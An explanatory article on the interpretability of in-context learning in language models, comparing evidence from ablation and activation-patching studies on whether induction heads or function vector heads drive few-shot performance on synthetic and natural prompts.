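# Synthetic in-context learning tasks and real few-shot prompts: do they depend on the same model circuits?

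## Few-shot prompts, attention heads and what it means to stress a circuit

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each worked example is called a shot, or demonstration, so a ten-shot prompt has ten of them. Few-shot prompting is a common way to use language models, but researchers looking for the parts of a model behind it often use artificial prompts because they are easy to control. In both kinds of prompt, the model has to supply the next word.

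```
lamp seven ox blue rent lamp seven ox
```

```
A joyless two hours. -> negative
The cast is superb. -> positive
I laughed from start to finish. -> positive
The ending makes no sense. -> negative
Dull, loud and far too long. -> negative
A warm and clever script. -> positive
My children begged to see it again. -> positive
The jokes were old in 1990. -> negative
Beautifully shot. -> positive
I walked out after an hour. -> negative
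The plot never gets going. ->
```

The right continuation is "blue" for the random sequence and "negative" for the film reviews. To get "blue", a model only needs to find the earlier "ox" and repeat the word after it. In the reviews, the arrow occurs ten times before the last line, followed five times by "positive" and five times by "negative", so a model that only repeats what followed the arrow has an even chance of being right. It also has to recognize that the last line is a complaint and that complaints in this prompt go with "negative".

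A study of random tokens explains something about the prompts that people write only if the same components inside the model produce the answers to both kinds of prompt.

### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a preprint on three models of three to four billion parameters, finds that the residual stream at a label token, such as the word "negative" at the end of the first review, carries both the identity of the label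 and the class of the sentence before it.

The second fact has to get there from somewhere, because it belongs to other tokens. Attention heads do the moving. Most layers contain an attention block, made of many heads that work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. A head computes its output in three steps:

1. For each token j up to the current one, it computes a value vector from the residual stream: vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
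2. At the current token i, it takes a weighted sum of those values: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The weights A are non-negative and sum to one.
3. It multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O rᵢ, and adds that to the residual stream at token i.

The weights A determine where the head attends, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues emphasize that the two are separable. If a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again, a head might attend from the second "vintage" to "cars" and raise the probability of "cars" as the next word. Another head could attend to the same place but copy something else.

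A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Llama-3-8B, a model that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total. Claims about a circuit for in-context learning usually involve a few dozen heads out of roughly a thousand.

### Ablation and activation patching

Two kinds of experiment support such claims. The first, ablation, replaces a component's output with an uninformative value to see what the model loses. The replacement may be a vector of zeros or the component's average output over many prompts, and this choice can change the result. Gao and Gao use averages and measure the loss as the drop in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of natural logarithm). A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct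 label about seven times the probability of the other. They report, for example, that removing a set of heads lowers the margin by 0.74 nats on average.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one prompt's run into another's, to test what that activation carries about the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and then uses one of them to overwrite the matching activation in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" gains on "Rome", that activation carries something about the landmark. If the saved activations came from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would instead locate activations that carry information about the prompt's language.

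The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activations it replaces are necessary to maintain it. If the answer depends on components A and B together, restoring A alone has no effect, but damaging A alone destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A restores the behaviour, but damaging A has no effect because B can still produce the answer. A null result in one direction is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no role.

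Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching experiments support conclusions only about the distribution of prompts the experimenter used. Ablation results have the same limit. Extending a result from toy prompts of random tokens to real prompts such as film reviews therefore requires separate evidence.

### Induction heads

Most of the argument concerns two families of heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in tiny two-layer transformers with no MLPs, where they could work out the mechanism from the weights. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. A "previous token head" in the first layer adds information to each token about the one before it. The induction head in the second layer compares the current token with that information at every earlier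 position, attends where the two match, and copies the token it finds there. In the random sequence above, "blue" holds the information that "ox" came before it, so the final "ox" matches that information.

To find induction heads in larger models, researchers use a score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeat them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. For a head a, the score is the attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence:

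S(a) = Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 1 to 50.

They average this over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the total attention, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over the whole text would score a little over 0.01. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) uses a close variant, with the 50 tokens repeated four times, and finds that about 3 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with a few reaching 0.98.

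A high score describes only a head's behaviour. "Induction head" has a mechanistic definition, the two-head arrangement in the weights, and a behavioural one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) introduced the behavioural definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* because reading weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. By this definition, an induction head is any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that induction would predict (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). Such a head need not use the two-head mechanism, but writers often explain that mechanism and then report heads they found by score in a thirty-layer model as if the explanation applied to them. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, one that relies on position information. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge in a footnote that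 their heads are induction heads only in the behavioural sense.

The score measures attention but not copying, the other half of the behavioural definition, so a head can score high without copying much. Olsson and colleagues describe one head, in a 13-billion-parameter model, that scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. On ordinary text it aligns words in one language with their counterparts in another, which would be hard to guess from its behaviour on random tokens.

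### Function vector heads

The other family came out of a search for the place where a model represents the task itself. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, begin with correct prompts for a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and average each head's output at the last token over many of them. They then break the prompts by shuffling the labels, so that France might go with Tokyo and Japan with Cairo. The model can no longer infer the relation reliably. While it runs on a broken prompt, they replace one head's output with that head's average from the correct prompts and measure how far the right answer recovers:

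score(a) = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, a's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt).

If the probability of "Lima" after "Peru" is 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. A head's final score is the average over prompts and tasks. Yin and Steinhardt take this score from Todd and colleagues. They use 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations. A function vector (FV) head is one that ranks near the top on this score.

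The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used ten heads out of 448. On six tasks with shuffled labels, the model's accuracy was 39.1 per cent without the function vector and 90.8 per cent with it. On prompts with no examples, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. A few heads therefore carry something very like a description of the task.

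The induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens. The FV score uses an intervention on real words to test whether a head's output helps restore a lost ability. If the two scores rank different heads at the top, the difference could therefore come from the kind of test, the kind of prompt, or both. Neither score shows what the model would lose without a head on a prompt that already works, which has to be measured by ablating the head.

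### Five levels of realism

The prompts in this literature fall into roughly five levels, so the labels "synthetic" and "natural" are too coarse to describe them. In the samples below, a semicolon stands for a line break.

| Level | Sample prompt and answer | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated random tokens | lamp seven ox blue rent lamp seven ox (*blue*) | Find the current token's earlier occurrence and repeat what followed |
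| 2. Letter patterns with arbitrary labels | X H X H: Foo; Z E W F: Bar; Q A Q A: (*Foo*) | Detect an abstract pattern and take its label from the prompt |
| 3. Natural sentences with arbitrary labels | The train was late and filthy -> bar; We danced until midnight -> foo; My room smelled of damp -> (*bar*) | Understand the sentence, sort it into a class and take the label from the prompt |
| 4. One-word mappings | France -> Paris; Japan -> Tokyo; Peru -> (*Lima*) | Recognise the relation and recall an answer that the prompt does not contain |
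| 5. Benchmark questions with meaningful labels | Premise: The bakery closes at noon. Hypothesis: It sells bread in the evening. Answer: No; Premise: Ana has two sisters. Hypothesis: Ana is an only child. Answer: (*No*) | Understand a passage and a question, where the label words already mean something |

Crosbie and Shutova work at several of these levels. Their letter tasks ask whether a string repeats two letters, ends in a run of one letter, or mirrors itself around a centre. In their word-pair tasks, a fruit with an animal is labelled "Foo" and a piece of furniture with a profession is labelled "Bar". Without examples, the models score at about chance on the two-way versions, as expected, because nothing outside the prompt connects a fruit and an animal with "Foo". For level five they use standard benchmarks, including BoolQ (questions about a passage), RTE (whether one sentence follows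 from another) and SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews). When they replace the meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar", a level-five question becomes a level-three question with the same text, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

The levels differ in more than one way. At level one, the model only has to copy. At levels two and three, the prompt contains both the right label and the wrong one, and the model has to choose between them. At level four, "Lima" does not appear in the prompt, so the answer has to come from what the model learned in training. If a head matters at level two but not at level four, the reason may be that the inputs became real words or that copying was no longer enough, and we cannot tell which from this comparison alone.

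At level five, a fall in ten-shot accuracy after an ablation may have nothing to do with learning from the prompt, because a model can often answer without any examples. Crosbie and Shutova therefore measure the gain from ten examples over none. Llama-3-8B showed no gain on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, and InternLM2-20B, the other model they studied, showed none on BoolQ or SST-2. They rightly left these cases out, since there was no in-context learning for a circuit to explain.

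Studies that call their tasks "natural" often use level-four tasks. Todd and colleagues describe the more than 40 tasks they built as "relatively simple". The six they picked as representative are antonyms, capitalising a word, country to capital, English to French, present tense to past, and singular to plural, and each turns one word into another. Of the 45 tasks that Yin and Steinhardt describe as natural language tasks, 37 come from that collection. These tasks use real words and real facts, which makes them considerably more realistic than tasks built from random tokens, but they are still far from a page of text with a question at the end. Level five also falls short of everyday use, since it has no long-form answers and few instructions, both of which Gao and Gao also place outside the scope of their study.

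### Where the question came from

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first hypothesized that heads defined on random tokens might explain in-context learning in general. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

They measured in-context learning as a model's general tendency to predict text better the more of it has gone before, rather than as accuracy on few-shot tasks. They noted that the literature also used the term for learning a specific task from a few examples. Their score is the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt later renamed this quantity the token-loss difference and flipped its sign, so that a higher value means a greater gain from context. The new name is worth adopting because it distinguishes the measure from few-shot accuracy.

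Olsson and colleagues found that in every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same narrow window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such rise. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do induction, one-layer models showed the rise too.

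The strongest evidence came from ablation. Removing induction heads at test time sharply reduced the token-loss difference, and in small models without MLPs it removed almost all of it. But these experiments covered only models of one to six layers, trained for the purpose. The researchers did no ablations on the full-scale models, which had up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and correlational for large models. They also noted that they could not rule out another explanation for the large-model data, in which training reaches a point where heads in different layers begin to work together in many ways at once, and induction is only one of those ways.

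Another of their observations should have raised doubts about the measure. After the jump, the token-loss difference was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, whereas few-shot ability grows with model size. The larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which a comparison of tokens 50 and 500 does not capture. Yin and Steinhardt have since reported that the token-loss difference and few-shot ability depend on different heads, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), a preprint, finds the same in three more models.

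Olsson and colleagues also studied prompts closer to a few-shot task, with lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The digit marks one of four categories, each pairing a month or colour with an animal or fruit. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model, which counts as an induction head on the random-token test, put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. So a level-one head was also active on a level-two prompt. This evidence covers only the attention of a single head, and they rated this line of argument no higher than "plausibility".

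### Stress, and three claims that need separating

"Important" is a slippery word for a head, and "stress" is a more exact one. A task stresses a component to the extent that removing the component harms the task more than removing matched control components does. In symbols, for a set of heads C and a task T:

stress(C, T) = (loss of performance on T without C) − (average loss on T without a matched random set).

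"Matched" means the same number of heads, preferably from the same layers, since damage to some layers hurts almost any task. Crosbie and Shutova match both number and layers. In their recursion task, where the pattern is a string like V D D D, Llama-3-8B scores 91.5 per cent with ten examples. Removing the 1 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowers this to 67.9, a loss of 23.6 points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowers it to 86.5, a loss of 5.0. The task therefore stresses the prefix-matching heads by 18.6 points, the difference between the two losses. This figure may change with the task, the model, the number of examples or the way heads are removed.

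With that definition, three claims come apart which the literature tends to run together.

A high induction score establishes only that **a head shows a pattern**. The head may still be redundant, or even harmful. In one six-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found that removing one induction head moved the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others. A head without the pattern can also matter. In a six-layer model without MLPs, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect much like undoing the early jump in training. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) measures pattern and importance separately. It scores the heads of models with up to 1 billion parameters for copying, switches off the top 2 per cent in each layer, and compares the damage with that from switching off an equal number of random heads.

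There is good evidence that attention heads can matter on a toy task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting synthetic token sequences, which stresses induction heads about as hard as a task can. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference.

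**A head matters on a realistic prompt.** Neither of the other claims implies this one. Showing it requires ablating the head on a realistic prompt, in a task where the examples help the model, and comparing the effect with matched controls. The claim can also hold for heads that a toy task would never pick out. Todd and colleagues note that their most influential heads mostly attend to the example answers in a few-shot prompt, much as induction heads would, but some of them don't attend that way on other texts with repeated tokens. A search that began with random tokens would miss those heads.

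Two studies have run the test on few-shot prompts above level two, and their conclusions differ. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (ICML 2025) conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on FV heads, and that induction heads that don't also score highly as FV heads matter little more than random heads in models above a billion parameters.

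## Which heads matter on pattern tasks and on natural few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova reach the opposite conclusion about induction heads from Yin and Steinhardt, but the two studies have no models in common and share only one dataset, SST-2. On that dataset, Llama-3-8B gains only 2.2 points from ten examples and InternLM2-20B gains nothing. The studies also remove different sets of heads, because Yin and Steinhardt leave the top function vector heads in place in their main experiment.

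| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-20B | Seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models, Llama 2 7B |
| Heads removed | Top 1% and 3% by induction score | Top 1% to 20% by induction score or by FV score |
| Control | Random heads from the same layers | Random heads |
| Tasks | Letter and word-pair patterns; seven benchmark datasets | 19 few-shot tasks: 11 from Todd and colleagues, four variants of their tasks, four on which item goes with which |
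| Measure | Accuracy; gain from ten examples over none | Ten-shot accuracy; token-loss difference |

Yin and Steinhardt did not test letter patterns or "Foo" and "Bar" labels, so their conclusion does not apply to that half of Crosbie and Shutova's result.

### Artificial patterns

A 1 per cent ablation removes about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads. Crosbie and Shutova replace the output of each of these heads with its average over long stretches of ordinary sentences. They then take the most probable of the permitted labels as the model's answer, so the model can't fail by producing an irrelevant word. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ten examples for the two-way tasks and twenty for the four-way task.

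| Task | Full model | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two-way | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four-way | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

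On the letter tasks, removing the top 3 per cent leaves the model within three points of chance. The two-way word pairs hold up much better at 1 per cent. The model gets nearly all of them right to begin with, so the correct label may lose a good deal of probability before any answers change. At 3 per cent the loss is 30.0 points, and it is 32.2 on a second set of word pairs. (The paper's text says "up to 18.3%", but that is the figure for a different intervention, the attention knockout.)

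InternLM2-20B shows the same pattern, with smaller losses at 1 per cent. It drops 14.7 points on Repetition, compared with 1.2 for random heads. Its largest loss is 36.0 points, on a four-way word-pair task at 3 per cent, compared with 4.2 for random heads.

The word pairs test induction heads on more than exact repetition. Crosbie and Shutova never show the model "mango monkey" as an example when the query is "mango shark", so the model can't rely on an earlier "mango" and has to treat one fruit as equivalent to another. Heads chosen because they find exact repetitions of random tokens also matter for this looser kind of matching.

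Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) later repeated these tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, and found much larger losses from removing fewer heads (*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*). They removed induction heads one at a time and measured recall on the pattern class, the share of patterned inputs that the model labels "Foo". With three or more heads removed, recall fell by 75.4 to 76.7 per cent on the letter tasks and by 53.1 to 63.2 per cent on word pairs.

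Some of that extra damage probably has causes other than lost pattern recognition. Doan and colleagues take the first token after the query as the model's answer, so the broken output that the ablated model sometimes produced counts as an error. On the letter tasks, recall on the unpatterned class rose when they removed three heads, so the model may also have drifted towards answering "Bar". A model that always answered "Bar" would have perfect recall on the unpatterned class and zero recall on the other. Their main results also compare repetition neurons with random neurons but don't compare induction heads with random heads. The rerun therefore supports the direction of Crosbie and Shutova's result more than it supports any particular effect size.

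It is unclear how induction heads could help with these tasks at all. In a ten-shot prompt, "Foo" and "Bar" have followed earlier colons equally often, so a head that attends to whatever followed an earlier colon finds both labels. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* offers a partial answer, using sequences that isolate the same problem. Each sequence is a random series of blocks, and each block is one of several fixed orderings of the same few random tokens, such as a b c, b c a and c b a. The token after c is a in the second of these blocks and b in the third, so the model has to identify which block it is in. A harder version builds larger blocks out of the small ones.

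In Qwen2.5 models, induction heads in early layers divided their attention among the earlier successors of a token, regardless of block. Some induction heads in later layers came to favour the successor from the right kind of block as the sequence went on. These adaptive heads rely on other heads for information about preceding tokens. When the researchers switched off one of these supporting heads, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but lost almost all ability to pick the right one. So a head that qualifies as an induction head on repeated random tokens may attend much more selectively on other inputs.

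In this study, ablating every induction head brought the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance, but the researchers do not report how many of those heads would also have ranked as FV heads. The result therefore shows that the removed heads matter as a set on such sequences, but not which of their properties matters. The test on natural language was much weaker. The researchers wrote 16 short texts in which, for example, "San" could lead to "Antonio" or "Francisco", and used each in two orders. An adaptive head attended more to the right name, but they removed no heads in this test, so it gives no evidence that the model needs the head to answer.

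### Benchmark questions

Crosbie and Shutova measure how much ablating heads reduces the ICL benefit, their term for the gain from ten examples, on benchmarks. On SUBJ, where the task is to judge whether a sentence expresses an opinion, ten examples raise Llama-3-8B's score from 52.6 to 74.7 per cent, a benefit of 22.1 points. Removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads lowers the benefit to 8.0 points, a reduction of 63.8 per cent, while removing random heads reduces it by 11.8 per cent.

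These percentages can mislead when the benefit is small. The most striking reduction, 113 per cent on SST-2, is a change from a benefit of 2.2 points to a deficit of 0.3. The paper gives the underlying accuracies in an appendix.

| Dataset | Question | Benefit, full model | Without top 1% | Without random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | Does the sentence express an opinion? | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 |
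| WIC | Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| ETHOS | Is the comment hate speech? | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes? | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

Only SUBJ has both a large benefit from examples and a large loss from removing induction heads that removing random heads doesn't reproduce. RTE loses about a third of its benefit when induction heads are removed, and none when random heads are removed. On WIC, removing induction heads causes a loss of 4.4 points, not much more than the 2.9 points lost by removing random heads. On ETHOS, removing random heads does more harm than removing induction heads. BoolQ has almost no benefit to lose. Removing random heads nearly triples that benefit, but only because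 accuracy without examples falls by 5.9 points.

The results for InternLM2-20B are similar. Ablating induction heads reduces the benefit it gets from examples from 20.3 points to 11.9 on SUBJ and from 6.0 to 3.8 on RTE, while ablating random heads reduces neither. WSC, the pronoun test, is an exception when 3 per cent of heads are ablated, as ablating random heads appears to reduce the benefit more than ablating induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova attribute part of this to a rise in accuracy without examples after the random ablation.

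The benchmark results support a role for these heads in ordinary few-shot prompts, but a smaller and less consistent one than the letter tasks suggest. The paper's phrase "a fundamental mechanism" describes the pattern-task results better than the benchmark results.

When the researchers replace the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", Llama-3-8B stays above chance on only three of the datasets, and induction heads matter on all three. The 1 per cent ablation lowers accuracy by 23.3 points on SST-2, 20.1 on SUBJ and 18.9 on ETHOS, whereas ablating random heads lowers it by 1.0, 4.6 and 8.0. With the original labels, the same ablation lowers ten-shot accuracy on SST-2 by only 2.1 points. The reviews and the removed heads are the same in both cases, so the change of labels explains the larger drop in this model.

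InternLM2-20B doesn't show the contrast on SST-2, where it loses only 0.7 points with the labels "Foo" and "Bar". With the same labels, it loses 18.4 points on RTE (2.4 for random heads) and 10.6 on BoolQ (1.2 for random heads).

### Blocking attention instead of removing heads

Removing a head removes everything it does, so these results don't show whether the task depends on the head's induction behaviour. Crosbie and Shutova address this with an attention knockout, which leaves the head running but stops it from attending to certain tokens. On word pairs, they stop each token from attending to any token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category as itself. A fruit can no longer attend to the animals that followed earlier fruits, nor a colon to the labels that followed earlier colons. The letter tasks have no word categories, so there they apply the rule only to labels,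 colons and line breaks.

In Llama-3-8B, the knockout lowers scores somewhat less than removal does. Applied to the top 1 per cent of heads, it lowers the Repetition score by 26.0 points, against 31.6 for removal. Applied to the top 3 per cent, it lowers the score on two-way word pairs by 17.2 points, against 30.0. In InternLM2-20B, the knockout lowers scores more than removal does, by 26.9 points against 15.6 on Repetition at 3 per cent. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend heavily on the induction pattern. Alternatively, a head barred from its usual targets may add misleading information because it has to attend elsewhere, which an average output would not do.

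The knockout shows that the selected heads need to attend to the example labels, but not whether they use them to copy a label or to build a representation of the task. In these prompts a label follows each colon, so blocking induction from colons stops the heads from attending to the example labels. This would impair any head that uses the labels, including an FV head, since Todd and colleagues found that their most influential heads mostly attend to the example answers. The experiment also has no control that blocks an equal number of other positions. Crosbie and Shutova ran the knockout only on pattern tasks, which they list as a limitation, so there is no such evidence for benchmark questions.

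### Removing induction heads while sparing function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt suspected that earlier ablations had removed two kinds of head at once. They first compared the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. The two groups were largely separate, with no heads in common in seven of the twelve models and an overlap of 5 to 15 per cent in the other five.

The two types of head also have a weaker connection lower in the rankings. In most of the models, the top FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the top induction heads are at about the same percentile on FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical top FV head would therefore rank roughly 50th to 100th on induction score. Removing the top 10 per cent of induction heads will probably also remove many of the top FV heads.

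Their remedy is ablation with exclusion. For a model with 1,024 heads, it works as follows:

1. Score every head for induction on repeated random tokens, and for FV on 26 few-shot tasks with shuffled labels.
2. Mark the top 2 per cent on each score, about 20 heads each.
3. To remove n induction heads, go down the induction ranking, skip any head marked as a top FV head, and stop at n.
4. Replace the output of those n heads with their averages and measure accuracy on the 19 evaluation tasks, with ten examples per prompt and 100 prompts per task.
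5. Do the same with the roles reversed, removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads, and compare both results with the removal of n random heads.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing FV heads hurt it more still. As more heads were removed, the effects of the two ablations converged, as expected if they were increasingly removing the same heads. With exclusion, in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still hurt it seriously.

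The ablation spared only 2% of heads, which makes the result for induction heads more convincing. Heads with FV scores just below the cut-off could still be removed, yet the ablation did no more damage than removing random heads.

The same light threshold weakens the evidence from the reverse experiment. FV heads tend to rank highly for induction too, so many of the FV heads that remain after the exclusion probably still score well above average on induction. The experiment shows that few-shot accuracy doesn't depend on the very top induction heads, but the heads that matter may still use induction-like attention.

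The test used to select FV heads also resembles the final evaluation more closely than the test used to select induction heads. The FV score and the evaluation both measure how much heads help produce right answers to few-shot prompts. Yin and Steinhardt use different tasks for the two steps, but 15 of the 19 evaluation tasks come from the same collection as the selection tasks or are variants of tasks in it. The induction score, in contrast, has to carry over from random tokens to words. This difference may account for some of the advantage of FV heads. It is also a good reason to use few-shot prompts when searching for the heads a model relies on to answer them, whatever one thinks about the mechanism.

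Evidence on how induction heads and FV heads come to be connected comes from training. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that become FV heads score highly for induction early on, then their induction scores fall as their FV scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head make the opposite change. Few-shot accuracy begins to improve at about the time induction heads appear, long before FV heads do, and keeps improving afterwards.

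They offer two conjectures. Induction may be an early, less effective version of the FV mechanism that eventually replaces it. Or FV heads may combine induction with other functions, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. They favour the first explanation, partly because FV heads that don't rank near the top for induction still matter so much, but note that it doesn't account for FV heads that never score highly for induction. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and then see whether FV heads still appear.

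The division into two families is also not clean in every task, because some heads could fit in either. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the prompt has an answer one too high. It identifies heads that write the function "add one" into the residual stream at the equals sign. Each head contributes a different piece of the function, and together they shift the answer upwards. The researchers call this function induction, because the heads are arranged much as in the ordinary induction mechanism but pass on an operation instead of a token. They found a similar arrangement in Llama-3-8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

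### Token-loss difference and model size

By contrast, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did. This held in models above about 345 million parameters, with the same exclusion, and the gap shrank as model size increased. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head mattered noticeably more than random heads.

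FV heads can still matter for predicting ordinary text despite the reversal, because the measure only compares the loss at token 50 with the loss at token 500. An ablation that adds 0.3 nats at both positions makes the model worse at predicting both tokens but leaves the measure unchanged. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, the 2026 preprint that repeated the exclusion experiment in three newly trained models, found something close to this. With 9 per cent of heads removed, the harm from losing FV heads was present early in a text and then largely levelled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing with position.

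In the one conventional model among the three, FV heads still mattered more than induction heads for predicting late tokens, but induction heads had a larger effect on the token-loss difference.

The preprint also confirms Yin and Steinhardt's ranking on 19 few-shot tasks, with removal of FV heads hurting performance more than removal of induction heads in all three models. The models have the same effective depth and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text in the same order, but they reach that depth differently. The conventional model, which has about 3 billion parameters, trains all its layers from the start. The second starts shallow and grows by duplicating layers during training, and the third runs one block of layers twice.

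Removing a larger share of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the conventional one. How much a model depends on induction heads therefore varies with how it was built, even when size and data are the same.

This complicates the trend with size that Yin and Steinhardt report. In their smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating induction heads and ablating FV heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew. But their models also differ in family and head size, and the FV scores follow no clear trend with model size. The scores are especially high in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, which have unusually large heads for models of that size, and low in both the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2 7B. The ablation trend may well be real, but twelve models from three families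 are not enough to attribute it to size alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work emphasized induction heads so strongly: the choice of metric, the overlap between kinds of head, and the use of small models. They consider the metric most important. These reasons have uneven support as explanations for why Yin and Steinhardt differ from Crosbie and Shutova in particular.

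The difference in metrics explains much of Yin and Steinhardt's disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference, but it can't explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

Model size doesn't explain the difference either. If induction heads matter less in larger models, they should matter little in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which are both larger than any model Yin and Steinhardt tested.

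Of the three explanations, only overlap could apply. Yin and Steinhardt have shown that it matters in their own models, where induction heads looked important until the researchers left the top FV heads intact. For Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, this explanation is a conjecture because Crosbie and Shutova did not calculate FV scores.

In seven of the twelve models, the top 2 per cent of heads on the two scores have no head in common, so sparing the top FV heads doesn't change which heads a 1 per cent ablation removes. If Llama-3-8B is one of these models, overlap can't account for the 31.6-point loss on Repetition or the damage on SUBJ. If the two groups do overlap in Llama-3-8B, a few shared heads might account for a large part of both results. Computing one more score for the model would show which is the case.

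A fourth explanation is that the tasks require different operations. Copying a label from the prompt can solve a letter pattern, but it helps little with a task like country to capital, which is typical of the tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's evaluation. Both studies could then be right about their own tasks. The results on SST-2 with and without "Foo" and "Bar" in Llama-3-8B also fit this explanation.

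The most direct support comes from an experiment that varies the task within the same model. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which carry over the meaning of a whole word. They find both by activation patching. For token heads, they copy a head's output from a prompt with a repeated random sequence into one without the repetition, and measure how much the probability of the correct next token rises. For concept heads, they use multi-token words, such as "waxwing", and measure how much the probability of the second token rises when the model is about to produce the first. A head that raises the second token's probability before the first is produced is probably carrying the whole word. Few heads rank near the top on both measures.

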